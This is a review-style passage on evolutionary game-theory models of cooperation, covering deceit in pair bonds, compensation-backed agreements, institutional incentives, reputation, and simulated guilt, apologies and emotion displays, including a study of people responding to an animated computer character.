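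Graser and colleagues' result conflicts with the pair-bond simulation at low noise, where forbidding divorce worked best for agents without bookkeeping or courtship. The two models differ in several ways that might explain this. For instance, Graser and colleagues' agents can follow rules that depend on long sequences of moves, while the simplest agents in the pair-bond simulation respond only to the last outcome. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* finds that cooperators and defectors can coexist when players leave defectors, so the option to leave can support cooperation without eliminating defectors.

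### What deceit did to cooperation

When deceit carried little or no penalty, it destroyed cooperation under most conditions. Emotional bookkeeping, which had been the more effective protection against noise, often made the damage worse. Courtship increased cooperation somewhat, and when deceit carried a very high penalty, courtship and emotional bookkeeping together restored cooperation.

Bookkeeping can make a victim more likely to tolerate a later defection, because a concealed defection strengthens the victim's attachment. In the earlier example, Ann's attachment is 0.54 when Ben first defects. If he conceals this defection but fails to conceal the next one, she has a 60 per cent chance of staying. If he had defected openly the first time, she would have had only a 47 per cent chance. The evolved strategies have the same weakness, since emotional agents cooperated most freely when their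 feelings toward a partner were strongly positive.

Sadedin and colleagues tested deceit costs of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. All are less than 2, the amount an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, so concealed defection always earned more than cooperation in a single round with a cooperator (at least 3.4 instead of 3). Single-round payoffs therefore don't explain why cooperation returned at high deceit costs.

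Liars do badly when paired with each other. Two agents that both defect and conceal it earn nothing from the game but still bear the cost of deceit, so when that cost is 1.6, each loses 1.6 a round. Because each perceives the other as a cooperator, neither has a reason to stop. An honest cooperator paired with a liar loses only 1, so once deceit costs more than 1, a liar does worse against a liar than a cooperator does.

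A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose a share h of the population are reciprocators, which cooperate with any partner who appears to cooperate, and the rest always defect and conceal it at a cost of c. If agents pair up at random and stay together, the average payoffs per round are

4h − 1 for reciprocators and 5h − c for liars.

These are equal when h = c − 1. If there are more reciprocators than this, liars do better and spread. If there are fewer, reciprocators do better.

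| Cost of deceit | Liar's payoff with a reciprocator | Liar's payoff with a liar | Share of reciprocators at the balance | Average payoff at the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | None | – |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | −0.8 | None | – |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | −1.2 | 20% | −0.2 |
| 1.6 | 3.4 | −1.6 | 60% | 1.4 |

When deceit has a cost of 1 or less, liars always do better than reciprocators and replace them. Open defectors, who earn 0 and have no concealment cost, then replace the liars. At a cost of 1.2, reciprocators and liars could coexist in the absence of open defectors, but both would earn less than 0, so open defectors could still displace them. The mixture can survive open defectors once the cost exceeds 1.25. At 1.6, for example, both reciprocators and liars earn more than open defectors, who gain little from reciprocators after the first round.

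In that mixture only 36 per cent of pairs consist of two reciprocators, so cooperation is partial at best. The calculation also leaves out noise, courtship and divorce, and it can't explain why cooperation recovered only when agents had both courtship and bookkeeping.

Imperfect concealment may be part of that explanation. The deceit state often gives only a probability of concealing a defection, so some cheats expose themselves. At a deceit cost of 1.6, each concealed defection gains just 0.4 over cooperating. An exposed defection gains 2, but if it leads to a divorce cost of 4, the cheat ends up 2 worse off than if it had cooperated. The cheat therefore loses its advantage if it fails to conceal one defection in six. When deceit is free, it loses its advantage only if it fails half the time. Courtship and bookkeeping help agents respond to exposed defections, which matter more when concealed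 ones gain so little.

Courtship may not have increased the penalty for deceit. It changed the agents' payoffs only through a fixed deduction, so a liar might have been able to fake cooperation during courtship without any further loss. Even if a liar did lose 1.6 for each concealed defection during courtship, the 4.8 lost over three would be small compared with what the liar could then take from a trusting partner over 50 rounds.

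Sadedin and colleagues apply these results to evolution. Animals that have never cooperated would at first often misjudge a partner's intentions, because they have had no reason to evolve an accurate sense of them. Emotional bookkeeping helps cooperation begin despite these errors. As social intelligence improves, deceit may become easier, and the same attachment would then leave animals open to exploitation. Cooperation would persist only in activities where deceit was infeasible or extremely disadvantageous to the deceiver.

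### How far the results reach

In many conditions the level of cooperation differed greatly from one run to the next. Sadedin and colleagues think this happens because populations shift abruptly between cooperative and uncooperative states. An average can therefore be misleading. If half the runs ended in nearly full cooperation and half in almost none, the average would be about 50 per cent, although no population had behaved that way. The settings changed the average level of cooperation but did not determine how any one population would turn out.

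The simulation also makes deceit hard to counter in some respects. The cost of deceit is the same whatever the partner has experienced before, and agents can't evolve better ways of detecting lies or notice that their payoffs are lower than they should be. A real animal that keeps losing weight while its partner appears to cooperate might eventually respond to its own condition, although it couldn't be sure of the cause. Because no tested cost reached 2, the experiments also don't show what happens when concealed defection stops being advantageous even against a cooperator.

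In other respects the model favours courtship as a test. The same cooperativeness state governs behaviour before and after bonding, so an agent can't follow one rule while courting and another afterwards. Its cooperativeness can decline as mutual cooperation continues, but this allows a similar switch only indirectly. A swindler that behaved perfectly until the bond formed would make courtship a much less useful test, even if it couldn't conceal its later defections.

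Agents also have no reputation. Each new relationship starts from the same base levels, so a cheat whose partner has just left looks the same as an agent whose partner has died. Reputation would increase the penalty for being caught, but it wouldn't affect cheats who were never caught. The newer models of partner choice don't settle how reputation would affect cheating, because Graser and colleagues also leave out reputation, as well as errors and deceit.

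The simulated agents form exclusive pairs and are not divided into males and females with different interests. Sadedin and colleagues think similar processes may operate in other relationships, such as those between male chimpanzees, which groom each other before they risk supporting each other in fights over rank. But they note that strong cooperation among unrelated animals is rare outside pair bonds. Animals with several partners have to divide their effort among them, and emotional bookkeeping and courtship may not be enough to keep them cooperating.

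## Agreements backed by compensation

Courtship and emotional bookkeeping only help partners who interact repeatedly. Strangers who will deal with each other once can instead agree in advance that whoever defects will compensate the other. Arranging such an agreement takes effort, and others can benefit without making that effort. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, used an evolutionary model to work out when arranging these agreements is worthwhile.

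### How the model works

Pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. If b is 4 and c is 1, the payoffs are the same as before, except that defecting on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. Before the game, an agent can propose that both cooperate. If the partner accepts, the proposer pays an amount a to arrange the agreement. If the partner then defects, it owes the proposer compensation of d. If the partner refuses the proposal, they don't play and both get 0.

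The population contains five strategies:

- Proposers offer everybody an agreement and cooperate with those who accept.
- Unconditional cooperators accept any agreement and always cooperate.
- Plain defectors refuse agreements and always defect.
- Fakers accept agreements and then defect.
- Free-riders accept agreements and keep them, but never propose one, and defect if nobody asks them to commit.

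With an arrangement cost of 0.5 and compensation of 2, the agent on the left earns the following from each partner.

| | Proposer | Unconditional cooperator | Plain defector | Faker | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain defector | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faker | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

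When two proposers meet, only one of them arranges the agreement, so on average each pays 0.25 and earns 2.75. A proposer who meets a faker loses 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by arranging the agreement, but receives 2 in compensation, which leaves 0.5. The faker gains 4 and pays 2 in compensation, which leaves 2. This is more than its victim earns, but less than the 2.75 a proposer would have earned in its place. Fakers earn nothing from one another.

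### How much compensation is enough

Suppose half of a large population are proposers and half are fakers. Each agent is equally likely to meet either type, so proposers earn more on average if

(b − c − a/2) + (d − c − a) > (b − d) + 0.

The left side adds a proposer's payoffs against a proposer and a faker, and the right side does the same for a faker. Rearranging gives

d > c + ¾a.

In the example, the compensation must be above 1.375, so 2 is enough. Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it does better than the other in an even mix of the two. If proposing is risk-dominant, then in a large population a single proposer is more likely to take over a population of fakers than a single faker is to take over a population of proposers.

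The formula agrees with the one Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) derived for an earlier version of the model in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*. Their general condition, d > (T − R − S)/2 + ¾a, becomes d > c + ¾a with these payoffs. They also derived a slightly stricter condition, d > c + ⅚a (about 1.42 here), under which a single proposer takes over a population of fakers more often than it would by chance. The 2013 paper describes the necessary compensation as roughly the arrangement cost plus the cost of cooperation, which would be 1.5. At that level a proposer loses nothing by meeting a faker, and above it proposers earn more than fakers in any mixture of the two.

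### Why free-riders are harder to stop than fakers

The 2012 simulations had no free-riders. With b = 2, c = 1, an arrangement cost of 0.05 and compensation of 4, the population consisted entirely of proposers 77 per cent of the time, of plain defectors 19 per cent, of fakers 2 per cent, and of unconditional cooperators 2 per cent.

When Han and colleagues added free-riders, proposers still dominated as long as arranging an agreement reduced their payoff only slightly. Once compensation was high enough to deter fakers, raising it further made almost no difference. Compensation doesn't affect free-riders, because they keep their agreements. A free-rider earns 3 from a proposer, while proposers earn only 2.75 from each other, so a few free-riders can always start to spread among proposers. Their spread is limited only because they defect against each other.

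In an even mix of proposers and free-riders, proposers do better if the arrangement cost is below two thirds of b − c, which is 2 in the example. In the simulations, where b − c was 1, free-riders took over once the cost passed this limit of about 0.67, and plain defectors then increased. Cooperation collapsed because hardly anybody was left to propose an agreement, even though free-riders would have kept one.

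Proposers can largely solve this problem by refusing to play with partners who won't pay half the arrangement cost, so free-riders have to contribute or stay out. This allows a higher arrangement cost, and it also lowers the compensation needed, because a faker must pay its share before it can cheat. The table applies the same even-mix test to both arrangements.

| | Proposer pays the whole cost | Partners share the cost |
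|---|---|---|
| Highest workable arrangement cost | ⅔(b − c) = 2 | 2(b − c) = 6 |
| Lowest workable compensation, if a = 0.5 | c + ¾a = 1.375 | c + ¼a = 1.125 |

Agents could also save money by arranging fewer agreements. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* studies a strategy in which an agent tries to predict what its partner will do and proposes an agreement only when it isn't confident in its prediction.

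Han and colleagues compared agreements with costly punishment, in which agents give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors without any prior agreement. When both cost little, punishers had to impose a penalty of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation as the agreements did. When both cost a lot, punishment worked better, because punishers also penalised the free-riders. Another advantage of agreements is that nobody can use them to punish cooperators, because only agents who accept an agreement and then break it have to pay compensation.

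In this model, the proposer pays only if the partner accepts. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017), Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues examined what happens when proposers must pay first, as when someone hires a lawyer before knowing whether the other side will sign. A proposer then loses 0.5 whenever it meets a plain defector, who loses nothing, so a lone proposer can't spread among defectors.

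Free-riders help in this case. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed them from the simulation, plain defectors took over. With free-riders present, the population usually settled into a mixture of proposers and free-riders. Their formula gives 83 per cent proposers for the example here, compared with 91 per cent when proposers pay only after acceptance. Free-riders probably help because they earn the same as plain defectors when there are no proposers, so they can become more common by chance. Once they exceed one sixth of the population, a proposer earns more than 0 on average and proposing can spread.

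In repeated games, the upfront cost mattered much less because a proposer pays it once for a long relationship. Free-riders generally reduced cooperation. Those games also allowed agents to apologise after a defection, and defectors exploited this if apologising cost too little.

### Who makes the defector pay?

A faker has no reason to pay the compensation voluntarily. The basic model assumes that someone always forces it to pay, but Han and colleagues also consider the case where the victim collects only with probability p. Proposers are then favoured only if the expected compensation, pd, is above c + ¾a. With compensation of 2, they must collect at least 69 per cent of the time.

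| Chance of collecting | Proposer's payoff from a faker | Faker's payoff from a proposer | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 2 | Proposer |
| 75% | 0 | 2.5 | Proposer |
| 50% | −0.5 | 3 | Faker |
| 0% | −1.5 | 4 | Faker |

If victims collect only half the time, raising the compensation above 2.75 would restore the proposers' advantage. However, higher compensation also makes false accusations more dangerous, and the model doesn't include them. An honest agent who accepts a proposal earns 3. If a court wrongly ordered it to pay compensation of 2, it would have 1 left, but if the compensation were 4, it would be worse off than if it had refused the agreement.

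Requiring a deposit solves the problem of a defector who won't pay. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also tested a deposit-refund scheme and found results similar to those with ordinary compensation. A landlord, a bank or a software contract could hold the deposit, but somebody would still have to determine who defected before returning it.

### Rewarding people for signing and for complying

An institution with its own budget can reward those who keep agreements as well as punish those who break them. Han (2021) compared these two uses of the budget in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*. When two players both sign an agreement, they share a participation fee. The institution then spends up to u per player, either on rewarding signers who cooperate or on punishing signers who defect. If cooperating gives the other player a benefit of b = 2 at a cost of c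 = 1 to the cooperator, a signer gains 1 by defecting, so u must be above 1 to prevent it.

With u = 2, agents who sign and comply are favoured over every kind of defector under rewards if the fee is below 6, but under punishment only if it is below 2. This is because punishment has no effect on agents who never sign, whereas a reward gives them a reason to sign. In the simulations, rewards produced more cooperation than punishment unless both the budget and the fee were small.

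Han then set aside part of the budget to reward anybody willing to sign. This often increased cooperation further, particularly when the institution used the rest for punishment. The higher the fee, the larger the share that should go to rewarding participation. But fakers also receive this reward, so the rest of the budget must be enough to deter them. If u is 2, less than half can go to participation, because more than 1 must remain. When the share was too large, fakers quickly became dominant.

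The comparison favors rewards in one respect, because Han assumes that the institution can raise or lower a player's payoff by the same amount for the same money. Han acknowledges that rewards may be more expensive when most people comply. A threat of punishment costs little if nearly everybody complies, whereas with u = 2 the institution would pay each honest player 2 to secure cooperation worth only 1 to each of them. A small participation fee wouldn't cover this, so the money would have to come from elsewhere.

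Occasional mistakes about whether to join an agreement slightly increased cooperation. Without mistakes, agents who cooperate only under an agreement and agents who sign but would also cooperate without one earn the same from each other. The second kind can therefore spread by chance, and defectors who never sign can exploit them. When mistakes sometimes prevent an agreement from forming, the first kind does better and displaces the second.

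Rewards don't always do better than punishment. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) studied two firms that both gain by choosing different technologies, a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that rewards consistently work better. But when one technology was much more profitable than the other, punishment did slightly better for many ways of dividing the budget, by up to about 7.5 percentage points in the rate of coordination. When the profits were closer, rewards did better over a wider range, by as much as 31 points.

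These institutions also always know who complied. In Han's model, a budget of 2 would no longer deter defection if fakers could hide their defection from the institution at least half the time.

### When signers can walk away

In many real situations, people can sign an agreement and then leave without cooperating or defecting. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, added this option. If an agent leaves, both it and its partner get a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Without rewards or penalties, the option to leave made agents slightly more willing to sign. But when signing had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero because most agents chose the safe payoff from leaving.

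Song and Han then compared a strict rule, which rewarded only signers who cooperated, with a flexible rule, which rewarded any signer who didn't defect. With b = 2, c = 1 and a payoff of 0.1 for leaving, a reward of about 0.75 under the strict rule was enough to turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators. The strict rule produced more cooperation because under the flexible rule some agents signed, left and collected the reward, and more did so as the payoff for leaving increased. The flexible rule could still give the population a higher total payoff when the payoff for leaving was high and the budget was small.

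Groups have to decide how many members must sign before an agreement takes effect. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, Flores and Han (2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid who played in groups of five. Each could contribute 1 to a common pool, which the program multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among the five. When r is between 1 and 5, the group does best if everybody contributes, but each agent gets back less than 1 from its own contribution, so the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

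With no rewards or punishments, agreements increased cooperation only when the threshold was three signatures. If fewer were needed, the successful agents didn't sign, and those who cooperated did so only when no agreement formed. This let them cooperate with one another while contributing nothing in groups where others had signed. If more were needed, only signers survived, including many fakers. The agreement then always took effect, so nobody could tell from a signature who would contribute.

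Punishing signers who defected produced the most cooperation when the punishment was strong and four or five members had to sign. When one signature was enough, punishment had no effect, because only agents who never signed survived, which left nobody to punish. Rewards worked about equally well however many signatures were required, because they made signing worthwhile in itself.

### Reputation in place of an enforcer

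In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) asked whether agreements could work without compensation, rewards or fines. In their model, 100 agents meet in random pairs and each decides whether to commit to cooperating. An agreement forms only if both are willing, and each then pays an arrangement cost. Everybody sees what the pair does next, and an agent that cooperates under an agreement gets a good reputation, while one that defects gets a bad one. If there was no agreement, nobody judges either agent.

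An agent never commits, always commits, or commits only with partners it considers good. It also never cooperates, always cooperates, or cooperates only under an agreement. Combining these options gives nine strategies.

| | Never cooperates | Cooperates only under an agreement | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits | Defector | Defector in practice, since it never has an agreement | Unconditional cooperator |
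| Commits only with good partners | Observant faker | Observant upholder | Observant cooperator |
| Always commits | Naive faker | Naive upholder | Naive cooperator |

This rule avoids a problem in older models of reputation. If Ann refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is a cheat, an observer who thinks well of Ben may conclude that Ann is the cheat. Under Krellner and Han's rule, Ann can decline an agreement with Ben and then defect without harming her reputation. They suggest this might help explain why people make some commitments, such as wedding vows, in public.

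In the standard simulations, each observer had a 1 per cent chance of mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse. More than 70 per cent of actions were cooperative in almost all cases where the benefit of cooperation exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and arranging the agreement. Observant upholders were the most common strategy at intermediate benefits, but they never took over permanently.

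The population instead tended to cycle. With a benefit of 5.5 and costs of 1 each for cooperating and arranging the agreement, a single observant upholder took over a population of defectors or fakers about 97 per cent of the time. Once everybody is honest, however, checking reputations does slightly more harm than good, because observant upholders occasionally misperceive an honest partner, turn them away and lose the 3.5 they would have earned. A single naive upholder therefore took over a population of observant ones 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a mutant with no advantage. Fakers then exploit the naive upholders until observant ones return. The cycle was often incomplete, because a few remaining observant upholders could stop the fakers from taking over.

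Observant fakers were more successful than naive ones. They make agreements only with partners who have good reputations, since those partners are likely to cooperate, and they don't waste the arrangement cost on other fakers. A single observant faker took over a population of naive upholders 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a naive faker. A small share of observant fakers survived even when cooperation was common.

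Cooperation became less common when its benefit was very large compared with the arrangement cost. Turning away an honest partner by mistake is then a bigger loss, so naive strategies spread, and fakers then become more common too. Krellner and Han speculate that people might benefit from spending extra on an agreement, as with an extravagant wedding, but the agents in their model couldn't choose how much to spend.

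### What if the record is wrong?

Reputation removes the need for somebody to collect payments, but it requires an accurate public record. Krellner and Han varied how often observers made perception errors. With no errors, about 90 per cent of actions were cooperative wherever cooperation was worth its costs. When observers were wrong 5 per cent of the time, cooperation was sometimes still high, but it fell considerably when the benefit far exceeded the costs.

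Errors can also be hard to correct. An agent that nobody trusts can't make another agreement and so can't restore its reputation, unless it meets a naive agent that will commit with anybody. This mostly affects fakers in the model, because an honest agent would lose everybody's trust only if all observers made the same mistake at once.

Two other assumptions remain untested: that every agent sees every interaction, and that nobody is mistaken about whether an agreement existed. Krellner and Han expect that relaxing these assumptions would harm the reputations of cooperators, improve those of defectors and possibly reduce cooperation overall. For example, a defector might escape blame by denying that it had made a promise.

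Deception would probably do more damage than the errors in the model, which affect each observer independently. Normally only about one observer in a hundred misperceives a defection, but a faker that concealed it would mislead all of them. If it could do this every time, it would keep an excellent reputation and, with the payoffs above, earn 4.5 a round from honest partners, compared with 3.5 for an honest agent. Krellner and Han add that fakers could spread false rumours about honest agents, who would then find fewer willing partners and have to rely more on the fakers.

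## Guilt, regret and smiles in simulated agents and machines

Attachment builds up over a relationship, but many emotions are reactions to a single move. An agent may get angry when its partner defects, feel guilty after defecting itself, or show regret so that others think better of it. Researchers have built simple versions of these reactions into simulated agents and tested how people respond when a virtual face shows them. In these models, an emotion is a rule for changing behaviour, a deduction from the agent's payoff, or a display that others can see, so the simulated agents don't have to feel anything.

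### Anger and gratitude

In the simplest version, emotions switch an agent between cooperating and defecting. In *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon simulated agents that become angry when a partner defects and grateful when it cooperates. A cooperating agent starts to defect after its partner defects one, two or three times, depending on the agent's character, and a defecting agent returns to cooperating after its partner cooperates one, two or three times. An agent that cooperates first and switches after a single move in each case behaves exactly like Tit-for-Tat, although it never considers its payoffs.

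The table compares this agent with a more tolerant one, which gets angry only after three defections but is just as quick to feel grateful. Each game lasted 200 rounds, with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. The first number is the agent's average score and the second is its partner's.

| Partner | Angry after one defection | Angry after three defections |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 199 / 204 | 197 / 212 |
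| Chooses at random | 449 / 451 | 372 / 630 |
| Probes for partners it can exploit | 533 / 533 | 443 / 668 |
| Plays Tit-for-Tat with occasional random defections | 228 / 233 | 449 / 523 |

Tolerance almost doubled the agent's score against the last partner, because a stray defection no longer set off a cycle of retaliation. Against the random and probing partners, it raised the joint score but lowered the agent's own.

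### Guilt that depends on the partner

Guilt responds to the agent's own defection instead of its partner's. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han modelled it as a cost, γ, that an agent imposes on itself after defecting. They compared non-social guilt, which an agent feels whatever its partner feels, with social guilt, which it doesn't feel toward a partner who defects without guilt. Social guilt has an additional cost, γ<sub>s</sub>, for observing the partner's feelings and showing the agent's own.

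Pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, for ten rounds in the simulations. There are six strategies:

- Unconditional cooperators always cooperate, and unemotional defectors always defect. Neither ever feels guilty.
- Agents with non-social guilt defect once, feel guilty, and cooperate from then on.
- Agents with social guilt also defect at first. They then reform in the same way, unless the partner defects without guilt, in which case they keep defecting.
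- Unreformed agents feel guilty but keep defecting anyway. One version has non-social guilt and the other has social guilt.

Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4, as in the model of agreements, and that γ is 2 and γ<sub>s</sub> is 0.1. Over ten rounds, the agent on the left earns the following totals.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unemotional defector | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
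|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | −10 | 26 | 26 |
| Unemotional defector | 40 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | 29 | −11 | 25 | 25 |
| Social guilt | 28.9 | −1 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

An agent with non-social guilt is easy to exploit. It feels guilty about its first defection even if its partner is an unemotional defector, so it loses 2, then another 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. If partners meet at random, defectors earn 11 more than these agents on average, however common each type is. An agent with social guilt keeps defecting against an unemotional defector and loses only 0.1 per round from checking. Agents with social guilt earn more than defectors once they make up about 4 per cent of a population in which all the others are defectors.

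Non-social guilt has a small advantage when everybody is guilt-prone, because it saves the cost of checking. This can produce a cycle. Social guilt replaces defection, non-social guilt replaces social guilt, and defectors then exploit the agents that no longer check. Social guilt does better than unemotional defection in an even mix of the two if

γ + (Ω + 1)γ<sub>s</sub> < (Ω − 1)(b − c),

where Ω is the number of rounds, b the benefit of cooperation and c its cost. In the example, the left side is 3.1 and the right side is 27. The social cost counts for much more than the cost of guilt, because an agent facing a defector has to keep checking but never feels guilty.

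Guilt also has to be strong enough to change behaviour. An unreformed agent with non-social guilt gains 36 from a partner with social guilt, but loses 2 to guilt for each of its ten defections and keeps only 16, less than the 24.9 it would have earned by reforming and checking. If guilt took away only 0.5 per defection, the unreformed agent would keep 31 and the reformed one 26.4, so the agent would do better to continue defecting.

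But guilt can be too strong. An agent with social guilt gains 1 over an unconditional cooperator by defecting at first, so if guilt and checking together cost it more than 1, unconditional cooperators do better. They can then replace the agents with social guilt, and defectors can exploit the cooperators. In populations where any agent could meet any other, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that social guilt and cooperation peaked when the cost of guilt was about equal to the cost of cooperating, provided that the social cost was low, and that non-social guilt did not evolve.

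### Guilt among neighbours

The results changed when agents played only with their neighbours and copied only their neighbours' strategies. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated 900 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and 1,000 agents in a scale-free network, where most agents have few connections and a few hubs have many. When cooperation had a benefit of 2 and the social cost of checking was 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated the grid for guilt costs from about 1 to 8. Non-social guilt survived at some intermediate guilt costs when the social cost was higher. In the scale-free network, non-social guilt became abundant when the benefit was 4, and cooperation was higher than on the grid.

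Such an exploitable strategy can survive in clusters. On a straight border in the grid between agents with non-social guilt and unemotional defectors, each guilty agent has three neighbours of its own kind and one defector. With the payoffs in the table, it earns 3 × 25 − 11 = 64. The defector facing it exploits only one agent and earns 36, so the defector is more likely to copy the guilty agent than the reverse. The cluster is weaker at its corners, where a guilty agent with two defecting neighbours earns only 28.

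However, clusters also protect unconditional cooperators. With a benefit of 4, these cooperators dominated the grid over a wide range of costs, so some of the cooperation there may not be due to guilt.

The model also leaves out Tit-for-Tat and other reciprocators. With the same payoffs, two Tit-for-Tat players would earn 30 each in ten rounds, and either would lose only 1 to a constant defector. Agents with social guilt earn 24.9 with their own kind and also lose 1 to a constant defector, so it is unclear what guilt adds in this game. This is partly because every guilt-prone agent starts by defecting and no agent makes mistakes.

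A more serious omission is the agent that looks guilty but loses no payoff for it. Checking for guilt protects an agent only if the guilt it sees is real. If an agent with social guilt were fooled, it would end ten rounds with −11.1, while the agent that fooled it would earn 36.

### Apologies, accidents and fakers

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes both accidents and fake remorse. The payoffs in its repeated prisoner's dilemma are R = 2, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 1. In the main simulations, one action in a hundred goes wrong, and a game continues after each round with probability 0.95, so it lasts 20 rounds on average.

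A guilt-prone player cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game unless the partner apologises. It also apologises for its own accidental defections, which reduces its payoff. A faker always defects and apologises every time, and each fake apology is convincing with probability p.

The same cost can deter a faker and barely affect a guilt-prone player because the faker apologises far more often. Over 20 rounds, a guilt-prone player has on average 0.2 accidents to apologise for, while a faker may need 20 apologies, each of which could fail.

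The following calculation leaves out accidents and assumes that once a fake apology fails, both players defect and the faker stops apologising. Two guilt-prone players earn an average of 40 each over the game.

| Chance that a fake apology works | Faker's average total if apologies are free | Cost per apology above which faking is unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.8 | None needed |
| 95% | 40.5 | 0.05 |
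| 97.5% | 47.1 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 60 | 1 |

Even apologies that require no sacrifice are safe to accept if fakers fail often enough. If the game continues after each round with probability n, faking is unprofitable whenever the probability p that a fake apology succeeds is below 2 − 1/n. This limit is about 95 per cent for games averaging 20 rounds and 75 per cent for games averaging five. Rosenstock and O’Connor likewise found that in longer relationships, guilt could withstand better fakers and apologies needed less sacrifice.

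They also ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings to measure how often guilt evolved from different starting populations. When fake apologies worked 95 per cent of the time, guilt evolved most often with an apology cost of 0.4. At 90 per cent, the best cost was 0.2. When apologies were harder to fake, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it harmed guilt-prone players and wasn't needed to deter fakers. Guilt became more likely to evolve if apologies cost fakers more than sincere players, perhaps because their partners found them less convincing and demanded more.

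Guilt therefore doesn't need an expression that can't be faked. This matters because guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no characteristic face or posture, as Rosenstock and O'Connor note. But their fakers defect openly every time, and a cheat who could hide its defections would not have to apologise.

### Regret in front of an audience

A display of regret can also influence people who were not involved. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help others who have a good reputation, even if they have never met. The simplest rule for assigning reputations is image scoring, which rates an agent as good if it cooperated last time and bad if it defected. Under this rule, honest agents also get a bad reputation if they defect by accident or refuse to help a known cheat.

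In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (2025), da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues tested whether observers could avoid these mistakes by considering the emotions that agents display. Agents with a cooperative emotional profile show joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting a partner. Those with a competitive profile do the opposite. Displaying an emotion doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and either profile can be combined with any strategy, so an agent that always defects can have the cooperative profile.

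The new emotional rule works like image scoring, except that an agent with a good reputation keeps that reputation after defecting if it has the cooperative profile. The researchers based the rule on an experiment, *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, in which people played 20 rounds against scripted partners whose initial reputation was positive, negative or unknown. In the simulation, observers apply the emotional rule with probability w and image scoring otherwise.

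The population had 50 agents, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 for cooperating. When each kind of error occurred once in 500 interactions, cooperation rose with w, the weight observers gave to emotions, until w was somewhere between 0.9 and 1, and then collapsed. When w was exactly 1, constant defectors took over.

A calculation shows why a little scepticism makes such a difference. Suppose a defector with the cooperative profile starts with a good reputation and plays 50 games against agents that help anybody with a good reputation. It earns 5 a game until an observer ignores its regret and gives it a bad reputation, and nothing after that. An honest agent would earn 4 a game, or 200 in total.

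| Weight given to emotions (w) | Average number of defections before the cheat loses its reputation | Cheat's average total over 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 197 |
| 1 | Never loses it | 250 |

In this simplified case, cheating becomes worthwhile when observers ignore the display less than about 1% of the time. When observers gave the display less weight, the cooperative profile spread together with the strategy of helping agents in good standing. A free display can therefore be informative, as long as observers disregard it often enough to catch those who misuse it. Once defectors take over, nobody responds to reputation and both profiles do equally well.

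The emotional rule had its largest advantage over image scoring when about one interaction in 50 contained an error. Adding emotions to Stern Judging, a well-known rule that is also based on the recipient's reputation, brought no benefit because that rule already handles errors so well.

Da Fonseca and colleagues consider it highly improbable that everybody would fake regret, partly because human expressions may be hard to fake. This reason is weaker for software, because designers can make it show regret whenever they want.

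### How people respond to a virtual face

People adjust their behaviour to such displays. In *Reading People’s Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had 40 participants play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Ethan, a computer character with an animated face. Ethan always defected in the first round and then played Tit-for-Tat. For half the participants, he smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them. For the others, he smiled after exploiting them and showed regret after mutual cooperation. Participants earned points that improved their chances of winning $100.

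They cooperated in 44.6 per cent of rounds with the first version and 23.8 per cent with the second. Both versions used the same smile, so the difference came from what had happened just before it. De Melo and colleagues call the process behind this "reverse appraisal". An emotion normally results from comparing an event with one's goals, so an observer who sees the event and the emotion can work backwards to the goals. A smile after exploitation suggests that the character wanted to exploit its partner.

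If this explanation is right, describing how the character appraises the outcome should work as well as showing its face. In a second experiment, participants imagined an outcome of the game and then saw Ethan's facial expression, a sentence giving his appraisal, both or neither. The sentence for joy was "I like this outcome", and in the one for regret he blamed himself. The sentences influenced people's decisions in the same way as the faces. Three further experiments supported the idea that people first infer how the character sees the situation and then use this to predict whether it will cooperate.

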